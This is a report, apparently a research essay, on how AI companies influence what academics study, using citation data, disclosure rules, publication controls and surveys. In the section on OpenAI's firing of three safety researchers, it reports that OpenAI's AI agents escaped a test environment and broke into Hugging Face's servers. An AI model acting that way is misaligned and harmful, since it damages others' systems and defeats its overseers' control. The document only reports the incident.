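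Amazon also chose the teams. Its *Call for Proposals* said a panel of Amazon scientists and security experts would rank applications by the novelty of the approach and the team's ability to carry it out. The tournaments began in March, with the final due in September and the winners to be announced in October. Every team had to publish a paper on its methods, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Each round therefore adds as many as ten papers to the academic literature, all on a problem that Amazon picked.

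The teams had some freedom within that problem. Penn State's team, for example, proposed using several AI agents together for red-teaming. But a team would have had to go elsewhere to study how programmers lose skills when they rely on an assistant.

It is harder to say how many students changed subject to enter. NOVA LINCS (2025), the Portuguese team's research centre, says the team's supervisors came from its multimodal systems group, which suggests security was not their main field. In an interview with CTU, the Prague team said that few research groups anywhere work on both cybersecurity and language models. If so, Amazon probably drew some of its ten teams from other fields. But it could have picked several of the few groups that already had experience in both, especially as it judged applicants on their ability to do the work.

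Amazon's ranking of applicants would allow the same near-miss comparison as for placements, as long as researchers left out the papers the contest required.

### What the companies added and what it cost

The clearest benefit of company involvement was the discovery that SecAlign could make a large model much less useful. The original tests, on models with seven or eight billion parameters, had shown little loss of usefulness. Anyone could have downloaded the 70-billion-parameter model, but training it would have been hard for a group with four GPUs. Without Meta, the Berkeley researchers might have found the problem much later, or a company might have found it only after putting the method into an assistant.

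Google's involvement helped in a different way, by giving an academic idea a route into a browser used by billions of people. Working without a company, Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH had heavily rate-limited access to one of Anthropic's best models, so they couldn't study it in depth.

Academics don't always benefit in return. Companies keep many of their defences secret, so Chen and colleagues could test OpenAI's instruction hierarchy only from the outside, with a simple handwritten attack. They couldn't run their stronger attacks on it or apply OpenAI's method to the models they were using. A published defence can also make companies and their customers overconfident. Company and university researchers later tested published defences together and broke many of them.

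Company ties may also have displaced research that Chen and Debenedetti would otherwise have done. Without Meta, Chen would probably still have worked on prompt injection, but on smaller models. Debenedetti would probably have studied the security of AI agents with Swiss public money, perhaps building more tests and fewer complete defences. Neither seems to have been likely to study loneliness among chatbot users or bias in hiring tools, so their company ties probably took little work away from those subjects.

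Meta gave researchers who already worked on prompt injection the means to produce more, so its choice of whom to support could still increase the topic's share of the field, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation. These two cases are too few to show whether that has happened.

The Amazon teams are the most likely to have given up other work, but that work was not necessarily on a neglected safety problem. A student in the Portuguese group who spent months attacking coding assistants might otherwise have worked on systems that combine text with images, which companies also want.

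## Company promotion, online attention and citations

A company can influence a student's choice of research topic even if she has never worked for a company or taken its money. Suppose a company lab writes on its blog about a paper that describes a new kind of attack and provides a benchmark for measuring it. Reporters cover the attack, and popular accounts on X share the paper. Other researchers cite it, run the benchmark on their own defences and publish the scores. A year later, a first-year doctoral student looking for a project finds twenty recent papers on the attack and two on loneliness among chatbot users, and concludes that the attack is a good problem to work on.

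Company promotion may bring a paper online attention and citations, and these may lead a researcher to choose a related topic without anyone paying or instructing her. If this happens often, companies influence even the safety papers that have no tie to them. Researchers have measured online attention and citations fairly well for AI in general, but they know much less about how citations affect the choice of topic.

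### Who gets the attention

Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, compared AI papers published from 2012 onwards. About 72,000 came from universities alone, 1,500 from companies alone and 3,800 from both together. They measured online attention with a score from the data firm Altmetric. The score combines mentions in the news, blogs, policy documents and social media, and counts a newspaper article for more than a tweet. Company papers averaged 28.6, compared with about 12 for university papers and 13 for joint ones.

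The median attention score was 3 in all three groups, so a typical company paper got no more attention than a typical university paper. The company average is high because a few papers spread very widely. Only 294 company papers had a score, and the top one scored 3,051. Without that paper, the company average would be about 18, which is still ahead but by much less.

A few widely shared papers may be enough to draw students to a topic. However, online attention scores don't show who started the attention, so they can't separate a company's own publicity from the interest of reporters and other researchers.

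### Whether attention brings citations

In Färber and Tampakis's data, attention and citations were only weakly correlated. Even a strong correlation could arise because popular accounts choose to post about good papers. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that scientists with more followers tend to post about papers with more impact.

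Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tried to address this problem in machine learning. They studied two X accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that usually post new papers within a week of release. They matched each posted paper with an unposted one from the same venue and year, on a similar subject and by similarly established authors. The papers AK posted had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

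To correct for hidden differences in quality, they used the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. They assumed that a post on X doesn't change a review score, so any gap in scores between posted and unposted papers should reflect the papers themselves. Their estimate of the effect of a post is

E[*Y* − *N* | posted] − E[*Y* − *N* | not posted],

where *Y* is 1 if a paper is highly cited and 0 if not, *N* is the same for a high review score, and E stands for the average. Before the correction, posted papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The corrected effects were smaller but still clearly above zero.

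This method works only if the qualities that earn citations also impress reviewers. A useful dataset may get mediocre reviews but thousands of citations, and someone who reads new papers every day could well spot it early. The matching also did not account for whether a paper's authors worked for a company, so the estimate may include some of the advantage that company papers have for other reasons.

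Randomised trials avoid these problems because chance decides which papers get publicity, but the available trials are from medicine and the life sciences. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024), eleven scientists with large followings each promoted ten randomly chosen papers on Twitter. The team also reviewed earlier trials, including one in which the headache journal *Cephalalgia* gave 24 papers a full publicity campaign. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* report two more trials.

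| Trial | Publicity | Papers with and without it | Online attention | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and colleagues | One post by a well-followed scientist | 110 and 440 | Score 81% higher after three years | 7–12% higher, not statistically significant |
| Headache journal | Press releases, graphics, videos and posts on several sites | 24 and 24 | Average score of 55.6 against 8.1 | 11–19% higher, significant in two of three databases |
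| *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* | One post from the journal | 89 and 88 | No detectable change in visits or downloads | Average of 5.4 against 7.1 after two years, not significant |
| *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* | Promotion on Twitter | 80 and 82 | Median score of 4 against 1 | Median of 1 in both groups |

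Publicity usually got papers noticed, but a single post raised citations little or not at all. AI researchers may respond more strongly to posts, since they use X heavily and their field moves faster than wildlife biology. A company's launch of a major paper is also more like the headache journal's campaign than like one scientist's tweet. But that campaign raised citations by less than a fifth, and companies' citation lead over universities is often far larger.

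### How large the citation gap is

In Färber and Tampakis's data, company papers averaged 83.6 citations, joint papers 70 and university papers about 17. The company average falls to 41 without Google's papers and to 24 without those of the three leading companies, which is still above the university average.

Strauss and colleagues also found that, on a fractional count, papers from the five companies they studied averaged 78 citations, while those from the six universities averaged 22. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations than any of the universities.

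They also used a regression to estimate a paper's chance of being among the most-cited 1%. The chance was below 1–2% for university papers and reached about 9% for company papers. The regression controlled for a paper's topic, but not its age, team size or authors' earlier success.

The method of collecting papers may have exaggerated the gap. Anthropic's and OpenAI's research came from the companies' own sites, while the universities' papers came from a public database. A company can leave minor papers off its site, but the database includes obscure university papers as well as famous ones. OpenAI seems particularly selective. The 59 OpenAI posts in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* cover 2016 to 2025, or about six a year.

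Selective websites can't explain most of the gap, though. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft together averaged 67 citations per paper, three times the universities' figure, even with Anthropic and OpenAI excluded. The data also mistakenly omit about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise the company average from 78 to about 87.

Average citations also vary widely between companies. OpenAI averaged 278 citations per paper and Microsoft 32, only slightly more than the University of Washington's 30. Affiliation with a large technology company is therefore not enough to make a paper highly cited.

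### Papers that companies fund

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* looks at who funded a paper rather than where its authors worked. The researchers collected about 49,800 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and took funders' names from the acknowledgements. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so "Big Tech" here includes some smaller companies. The main comparisons cover 2018 to 2022.

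Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding. Funded papers may have more citations because money improves research, or because funders choose researchers who were already doing well.

The study's best-known figures are less reliable. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. The researchers calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. A group has an h5-index of 570 if 570 of its papers from the past five years have at least 570 citations each. The 12% is therefore the share of company-funded papers with at least 570 citations, while the 4% is the share of the much larger publicly funded group with at least 893. Papers in a bigger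 group need more citations to count as high-impact, which lowers the group's percentage.

They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and take it to mean that funding explains 13.3% of the variation. But the share explained is the square of the correlation, so it would be under 2%.

Company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, which the study describes as insular, but the other two groups favoured their own papers even more. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, give better evidence of insularity among company researchers. They found that company-only teams were especially likely to cite one another, while academic teams cited both groups more evenly.

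Company-funded papers also cited newer work. Their references were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding and 5.03 for unfunded papers, a difference of about three months at most. This could simply reflect companies' interest in language processing, where useful papers tend to be recent.

### Resources, researchers and access to models

Company papers might get more citations because companies promote them, but there could be other reasons. Companies have more computing power and data, they may employ better researchers, and they can study models that outsiders can't.

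Färber and Tampakis's comparison with electrical engineering supports the explanation based on resources. In that field, company papers averaged 7.4 citations and university papers 8.3. If a company's name and publicity were enough to attract citations, company papers should have had an advantage there too. In AI, the gap was close to zero in 2012 and grew as methods that needed large amounts of data and computing power became dominant. The comparison is imperfect because engineering companies probably have less reason to publicise their papers than Google does.

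The quality of researchers seems to matter as well. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that young, highly cited academics from leading institutions are the most likely to move to companies. Liang and colleagues used about 149,000 AI conference papers to test how much this could explain the citation gap between company and academic papers. Before adjustment, papers by company teams had about 30% more citations after three years than papers by academic teams, assuming their model uses natural logarithms. The gap fell to about 20% after they adjusted for team size, field, year and the authors' seniority and citation records. For joint teams, the lead over academic teams fell from about 63% to 39%.

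These adjustments may remove too much, because adjusting for a researcher's citation record hides some of publicity's effect if publicity has already raised that record. Färber and Tampakis also cite an earlier study in which AI researchers' citations rose soon after they joined a company. The same people had less impact before they moved, so talent can't explain the rise, but better equipment or more publicity could.

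The effect of model access on citations is harder to test. Only OpenAI could describe how it trained its own models to follow instructions, and researchers who use the method or its results have good reason to cite its paper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* similarly notes that many citations of the paper on PyTorch, a free software library that Meta created, only acknowledge the use of a tool. A fair test would compare company and university papers about the same openly released model. If the company papers still had three times as many citations, exclusive access couldn't be the reason.

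In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) gave every paper submitted to a web-search conference to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers and two who could not. Knowing that a paper came from a top company multiplied the odds of a positive review by 2.1. A paper with a 25% chance of a positive review would have about a 41% chance if reviewers knew it came from a top company.

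The two sets of reviewers weren't perfectly comparable, because reviewers could request papers and those who saw the names preferred papers from top institutions. But *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) supports the same conclusion. It found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell after ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018. Reviewers at conferences that hide names should now be less influenced by a company's name, but anyone choosing what to read or cite can still see it.

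Promotion alone is therefore unlikely to explain why company papers average three or more times as many citations. It could explain much of the 20% gap that remained in Liang and colleagues' adjusted comparison, since the headache journal's campaign had an effect of roughly that size. Computing power, which they didn't measure, could also explain much of that gap.

### From a citation to a topic

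Researchers cite papers for many reasons, and most citations don't mean that someone has changed topic. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, come closest to measuring whether researchers take up ideas from the papers they cite. They treated phrases in the abstracts of about 166,000 AI papers as ideas and tracked which ones reappeared in later work. For each phrase and each group of institutions, they calculated

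number of papers that cite a group's paper containing the phrase and repeat it ÷ number of papers that cite a group's paper containing the phrase.

If 100 papers cite Google papers that mention "transfer learning" and 30 of them mention it too, the result is 0.3.

On average, phrases from large technology companies spread no better than phrases from universities. But when Giziński and colleagues compared the same phrase across groups, researchers repeated it more often after citing a technology company's paper. This may mean that companies help set the research agenda, that people cite company papers for a specific tool and then name the tool, or that they were already working on the subject when they found the paper. The data stop in 2020 and contain almost nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic.

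In *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, Chow and Poon, students at the University of Hong Kong, ask whether highly cited papers also change a field's direction. They analysed 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021. They counted each paper's citations over five years and calculated its disruption index, which depends on what later papers cite alongside it. A new jailbreak paper, for example, counts as disruptive if later papers cite it but not the work it built on, and as consolidating if they cite both.

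After adjustment, company papers had a 19.3% chance of being in the top tenth for citations, compared with 15.4% for joint papers and 9.4% for university papers. University papers had the highest chance of being in the top tenth for disruption, at 10.3%, compared with 7.8% for both company and joint papers.

Liang and colleagues found the opposite on disruption. Company papers scored 42% higher on average than academic ones. They used conference papers and compared unadjusted averages, while Chow and Poon included journals and preprints and looked only at the top tenth. Liang and colleagues also found that academic papers were more novel, meaning they cited more unusual combinations of earlier work. The evidence that company papers get more citations is therefore much firmer than the evidence about who changes a field's direction.

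A low disruption score wouldn't rule out company influence on research topics. If a company paper on prompt injection persuaded fifty students to join an existing line of research, and they all cited the earlier papers too, the index would class the company's paper as consolidating, even though it had changed what the students worked on. Chow and Poon also stress that their results are associations and that the index doesn't directly measure quality or novelty.

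Research topics can shift quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the number of papers on large language models at ACL, the main language-processing conference, rose steeply after 2022, to about 445 in 2025. The number of papers on older, more specialised topics levelled off, so their share fell. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 must have contributed a lot to this shift. But researchers may have switched because language models had become so useful, and might have done so even if OpenAI had hardly advertised them.

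### Blog posts about academic and fellowship papers

OpenAI's paper on following instructions shows how hard it can be to link a company's promotion of research to citations. Strauss and colleagues recorded an earlier version from OpenAI's website, titled "Aligning language models to follow instructions". Their record for that version contains no citations, while the later paper had about 13,000. Combining the two records still wouldn't show how many readers came from OpenAI's website, or how many changed topic after reading the paper. OpenAI's own staff wrote the paper, so it also provides little evidence of how a company's publicity affects outsiders' work.

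Anthropic's fellowship would make a better test, because the company publicises some of its fellows' research. For example, someone could trace the influence of the fellows' paper about models that pass on a preference for owls by collecting the papers that cite it, checking what their authors had worked on before, and asking them where they first heard of it. None of the studies described here does this for an academic or fellowship safety paper, and none measures whether a company's blog post changed what other researchers studied next.

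Anthropic could test whether its blog draws outside researchers to a topic by choosing at random which fellows' papers to feature. Researchers could then compare how many people with no tie to the company took up each paper's topic over the next two years. With a few dozen fellowship papers, the trial could detect only a large effect. Branch and colleagues promoted 110 papers and still couldn't distinguish a 12% rise in citations from chance, and a blog post probably affects people's choice of topic less than it affects what they cite.

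## Publication control and disclosure of ties

Companies can promote papers they like and stop their own researchers from publishing papers they don't. For example, an intern may want to spend her placement studying lonely chatbot users. Her supervisor at the company may persuade her to study prompt injection instead. Or she may finish the study and find that the company won't let her publish it, in which case the research has been done but other people can't read it. Either way, a count of published papers won't include one on loneliness from her placement.

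A university could guard against a refusal to publish by negotiating publication rights before Ines starts, but her supervisor could still talk her out of the topic. An intern who expects a refusal also has good reason to choose a subject the company is less likely to object to.

### Who needs permission to publish

In their 2025 article on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Interns are normally on the payroll, so Ines would presumably need approval too. The company has more control over her if she used its unreleased model or its customers' conversations, because she can't repeat the study at her university.

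A university supervisor who also works at a company lab has two employers with different rules. If the company contract has a non-disclosure clause, the supervisor may learn something there that they can't use in a university paper or share with a student who needs it.

When academics and company staff write a paper together, the company has less control over the academics than over its staff. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Google fired its researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models. The paper still came out in 2021, with an academic, Emily Bender, as first author.

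Outside partners work under terms agreed for each project. Strauss and colleagues say company approval is typical but don't count how often it applies. In Anthropic's pilot, the company could object only on a few grounds.

A company that controls the design of a study may not need a veto over the paper. When Meta worked with academics on the 2020 US election, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, which the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". In a later project with the Center for Open Science, Meta agreed to give four labs data about teenage users. That project uses registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. But the labs aren't allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw, so they can't study a harm that Meta's own researchers had already found. Those researchers found that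 "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

### Stricter review at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. It cited seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers also said the company had held back work showing Google's models performing poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's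 models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

Most placements last six months or less. If Ines had written a "strategic" paper there, it might have come out too late to help her get her next job. A student who knew this might well choose another topic.

If the scientists' accounts are right, papers on defences pass Google's review more easily than papers showing that a model is weak. CaMeL, the prompt-injection defence from ETH Zurich and Google, came out the month before the report and fits this pattern, but one paper is weak evidence. Such filtering would make a company's published research look more focused on product defences than its internal research is. The anonymous accounts don't show how often Google stopped a paper, or how many of those papers had academic co-authors.

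More recent complaints concern what staff may say in public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on criticism. When they were hired, most had signed a ban on disparaging the company, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting. It was unclear whether Google could enforce the ban. Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new employees, but researchers want it to change the older contracts too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The position of former employees matters most for academic research, because those who return to universities may want to criticise the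 company's models in their papers.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had done.

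The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni wrote separately that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

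Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR after a group of its own AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

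Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying to make a system safer. Outsiders can't judge between them without knowing what the three shared, what the rules said, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for similar conduct, and none of that is public.

OpenAI's dismissals are weak evidence about academics, because the three people dismissed were employees and the dispute was about sharing information with outsiders, not about a research paper. OpenAI can't dismiss a professor from a university, but it could end an intern's placement or decide not to hire her. A student who hopes to work there might therefore become more careful about what she says, though the dismissals don't show that any student has changed topic.

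### What conferences ask authors to declare

NeurIPS (2026) has the most detailed rule of the three main machine-learning conferences. If a paper is accepted, its authors must list any outside support for the work in the 36 months before submission, including stipends and cloud computing. They must also list other financial relationships from the same period that people might think influenced the paper, however small the sum. These include part-time jobs, sabbaticals and money "promised to be paid". NeurIPS already asked for both kinds of information in 2020.

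ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to disclose conflicts of interest when they submit a paper, for example if a company funds an evaluation of its own product. The programme chairs and integrity chair see the disclosure, but reviewers normally don't. If ICML accepts the paper, the authors add a brief statement of relevant conflicts and financial support.

ICLR 2027 requires a statement about the use of AI tools, but the ethics statement, where authors may cover subjects such as conflicts and sponsorship, is optional. In language research, ACL (2024) requires authors to disclose conflicts confidentially, so readers can't see the disclosures. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a simple statement or checkbox at submission to make conflicts transparent, and note that the same authors must already declare them in academic journals.

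Here is how the rules would apply to some of Ines's possible ties.

| Tie | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company grant that paid for the work | Must declare | Must declare | Optional |
| Free credits used for the work | Must declare | Should declare as financial support | Optional |
| Paid internship last year, on another project | Must declare if the company is broadly relevant | Depends on whether it could seem to influence the paper | Optional |
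| Paid internship four years ago | Outside the 36 months | No time limit given, so a matter of judgement | Optional |
| Signed job offer | Probably, as money promised | A matter of judgement | Optional |
| Job application, or the hope of a job | No | Unlikely, unless she regards it as a substantive conflict | Optional |

The hope of a job is the hardest of these ties to cover with a disclosure rule. A conference can't sensibly ask authors to list every company they would like to work for. It could ask about applications and unsigned offers, but students might not want their current supervisors to read the answers.

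Conferences also collect information they don't print on papers. NeurIPS asks authors to keep public profiles on OpenReview, the site that handles submissions, and to list all their affiliations there, even a post that takes up a fifth of their time. ICML tells them to record recent collaborations, including internships. The conferences use these records to keep reviewers from judging papers by people they have worked with. A reader could look up Ines's supervisor and find his company post, but few readers will do that for every author.

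The NeurIPS and ICML rules deal mainly with money and conflicts of interest. Neither specifically requires authors to disclose whether a company had the right to approve, delay or change a paper, so Ines could declare her grant in full without mentioning that the company had removed a section.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Disclosure rules work only if authors follow them. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked how well authors comply in a field that also depends on companies for data. They examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted funding, employment and collaboration with company staff within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

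A tie was apparent somewhere in 20% of the papers, while public records revealed ties for 49%. Of the 227 papers with an explicit declaration of no competing interests, 42% had at least one tie.

The most common tie was past collaboration, which many authors may not consider a competing interest. The NeurIPS rule covers financial relationships, so someone who had once written a paper with a Microsoft employee without being paid would have nothing to declare. The share of papers with undisclosed financial ties must therefore be lower than these figures suggest. But public records miss a lot of funding. The researchers checked journal editors' CVs and found that these records showed company funding for only 14% of the years in which an editor had received it.

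The ties were concentrated in a small group. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. Editors with ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed this. The researchers estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer, counting anonymous reviewers. The reviewer part of this estimate relies on 82 reviewers who agreed to be named, and they may not be typical.

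Papers with company ties also differed in topic. They were over-represented in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms themselves work. Their share of mental health research was about as expected. Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that companies draw attention to users' choices and away from product design, but they can't tell whether companies steer researchers toward certain topics or choose researchers who already study them. A similar skew in language model safety would mean more work on malicious users and less on how a chatbot affects people when it works normally.

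The percentages can't be applied to safety research, which has different journals, companies and customs. But the survey of CVs at the 2022 language conference found a similar gap, as people had many more ties in their careers than appeared on their papers.

### How independent the evaluators are

The same question arises for organisations that test companies' models. In November 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on embedded evaluators, who would work inside AI companies much as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. One of the letter's conditions was that companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

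In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many of the forum's own members don't meet that condition. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Those charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. His examples include Page Hedley, head of the evaluator Guidelight, who previously worked for OpenAI, a research centre and a charity from this network. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if investors in oil companies had paid for the groups that inspect those companies.

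Bak-Coleman also used METR's own policy against the evaluators. METR asks its staff to record any conflicts of interest among the people working on an assessment, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the details would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks the public might well trust it materially less if it knew about the wider network of money and jobs. This stretches METR's test from the staff on a particular assessment to an organisation's funders and their investments.

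He documents connections but doesn't show that any of them led an evaluator to soften a finding. He acknowledges exceptions among the members and says his point is about the structure, not individuals' intentions. The direction of any bias is also hard to predict. A donor with a stake in an AI company may want favourable results, while one who fears an AI catastrophe may want alarming ones. Either could influence what evaluators test for. For example, an evaluator could report its results honestly but look only for catastrophic abilities and never study harms such as loneliness.

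A ban on hiring former AI company staff would deprive evaluators of useful experience. Evaluators could more easily disclose their funders, their staff's previous employers and any shares they hold, and keep people with recent ties off assessments of their old companies.

### Whether disclosure would change what people study

Disclosure is most useful when a paper makes a claim that suits its funder. If a company paid for a study that found its chatbot safe, readers can look harder at the methods or wait for someone else to repeat it. Disclosure is less useful for a prompt-injection defence, which works equally well whoever paid for it. Knowing about the grant also doesn't give readers the study of lonely users that Ines might have done instead.

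Disclosure is unlikely to change a student's choice of topic directly, because she would fill in the NeurIPS statement after the conference had accepted her paper, long after she chose the problem. She may not see the tie as something to avoid. In the 2017 experiment at a web-search conference, papers from top companies did better when reviewers could see where the authors worked. A student might reasonably expect a line about a placement at Google to help her career.

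Disclosure could still indirectly change what researchers study, by informing funders. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that public agencies could use it to find and fund independent researchers, which might pay for work that companies don't want. The agencies would need reliable disclosures. In the social media papers, authors left out more than half of the ties, so an agency that trusted their declarations would have given some of its money to people who already had company support.

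## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

The obvious way to find out why Ines gave up interpretability is to ask her, since a disclosure form can record a grant but not her reasons. Several groups have asked AI researchers what they think of company influence, but mostly about its effect on the field rather than on their own work. In one interview study, researchers asked 90 academics more directly about their goals, careers and funding. All of this evidence covers AI or language research in general, not safety research.

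### Language researchers before ChatGPT

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on language processing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They ran the survey in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. They advertised it on Twitter, at the field's main conference and through its professional association, and gave $10 to charity for each response. Of the 480 people who completed it, they analysed the responses of the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's leading venues in the previous three years. Those 327 were roughly 5% of the approximately 6,300 people who met that condition.

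One statement read, "Private firms have too much influence in guiding the trajectory of the field." Respondents could agree or disagree, weakly or fully, with no neutral option. Of those who took a side, 74% agreed. The figure was 82% among academics and 58% among people in industry.

Academics made up 73% of the sample, but with equal numbers from each sector, 70% of respondents would still have agreed. Who chose to answer is a bigger concern. Americans were heavily over-represented, Chinese researchers were under-represented, and more than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. People who resent companies' role may also have been keener to take part, but that makes it harder to explain why 58% of industry respondents agreed, since they had less reason to complain.

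Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree, by choosing one of five ranges. The average guess was more than 15 points too low. The method accounts for a little of this, since a correct choice of 60–80% counted as a guess of 70%. But if everyone had chosen that range, the average would have been only four points too low. Respondents also underestimated how common other critical views were. For example, 67% thought that most research in the field was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than they had guessed.

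Mistakes like these could affect what people study. Michael and colleagues point out that a junior researcher may avoid a topic she considers important because she thinks the community doesn't value it and reviewers will reject it. Suppose a student wants to study lonely chatbot users but believes that most of her colleagues are happy with companies' priorities. She might study prompt injection to please them, even though they would have welcomed the other project. The survey had no question about whether anyone had done this.

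The survey also didn't cover whether companies had changed the respondents' own research. Someone could agree with the statement because companies hire the best students, or because everybody uses their models, without believing that any academic had switched topic because of them. The answers are more than four years old, and researchers may since have become more worried as companies' lead grew, or less worried as they got used to companies' products.

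### A larger survey in 2024

A team at University College London (UCL) put a similar statement to a much broader group. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 99,516 people who had posted AI preprints between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey, in English only, ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. They worked in 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations.

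A majority agreed that "The technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". Because it mentions priorities, this statement is closer than the 2022 one to the third premise, that ties change which problems academics choose. An earlier report on the same survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), also lists concern about who sets research agendas among its main findings. Both surveys found concern about industry's role, but they used different wording and sampled different people, so comparing them can't establish whether concern grew between 2022 and 2024.

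Few respondents named company influence as their main worry, however. The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three labels. Concentration of power came up in 3.9% of answers, development for profit in 3.2%, technology companies in 2.1% and the state of AI research in 0.9%. Together, these labels cover at most about a tenth of the answers. Many researchers seem to think that companies have too much say over research, but don't consider it their biggest worry about AI.

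Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse at 9.9%. An academic who studies jailbreaks may therefore be acting on a concern that many colleagues share, regardless of what companies want. Another 2.3% of answers, or about 85, mentioned the loss of skills through reliance on AI, the subject on which Chalkidis and Søgaard's searches found no conference papers. Some researchers do care about it, although few of those 85 people may have the training to study it.

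### Where academics and industry researchers agree

Existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, was the main worry in 3.4% of answers. Karanam, the UCL team member who did most of the sorting, writes in the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share was about the same in universities and in industry. The two groups also gave fairly similar answers to several other questions.

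| View | Academia | Industry | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 82% | 58% | Michael and colleagues, 2022 |
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% | 43% | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
| Main worry is existential risk | About 3% | About 3% | Karanam, 2024 data |
| Main worry is hype | 4% | 7% | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
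| Main worry is the effect on jobs | 7% | 9% | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
| Main worry is harm to the environment | 2% | 0% | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |

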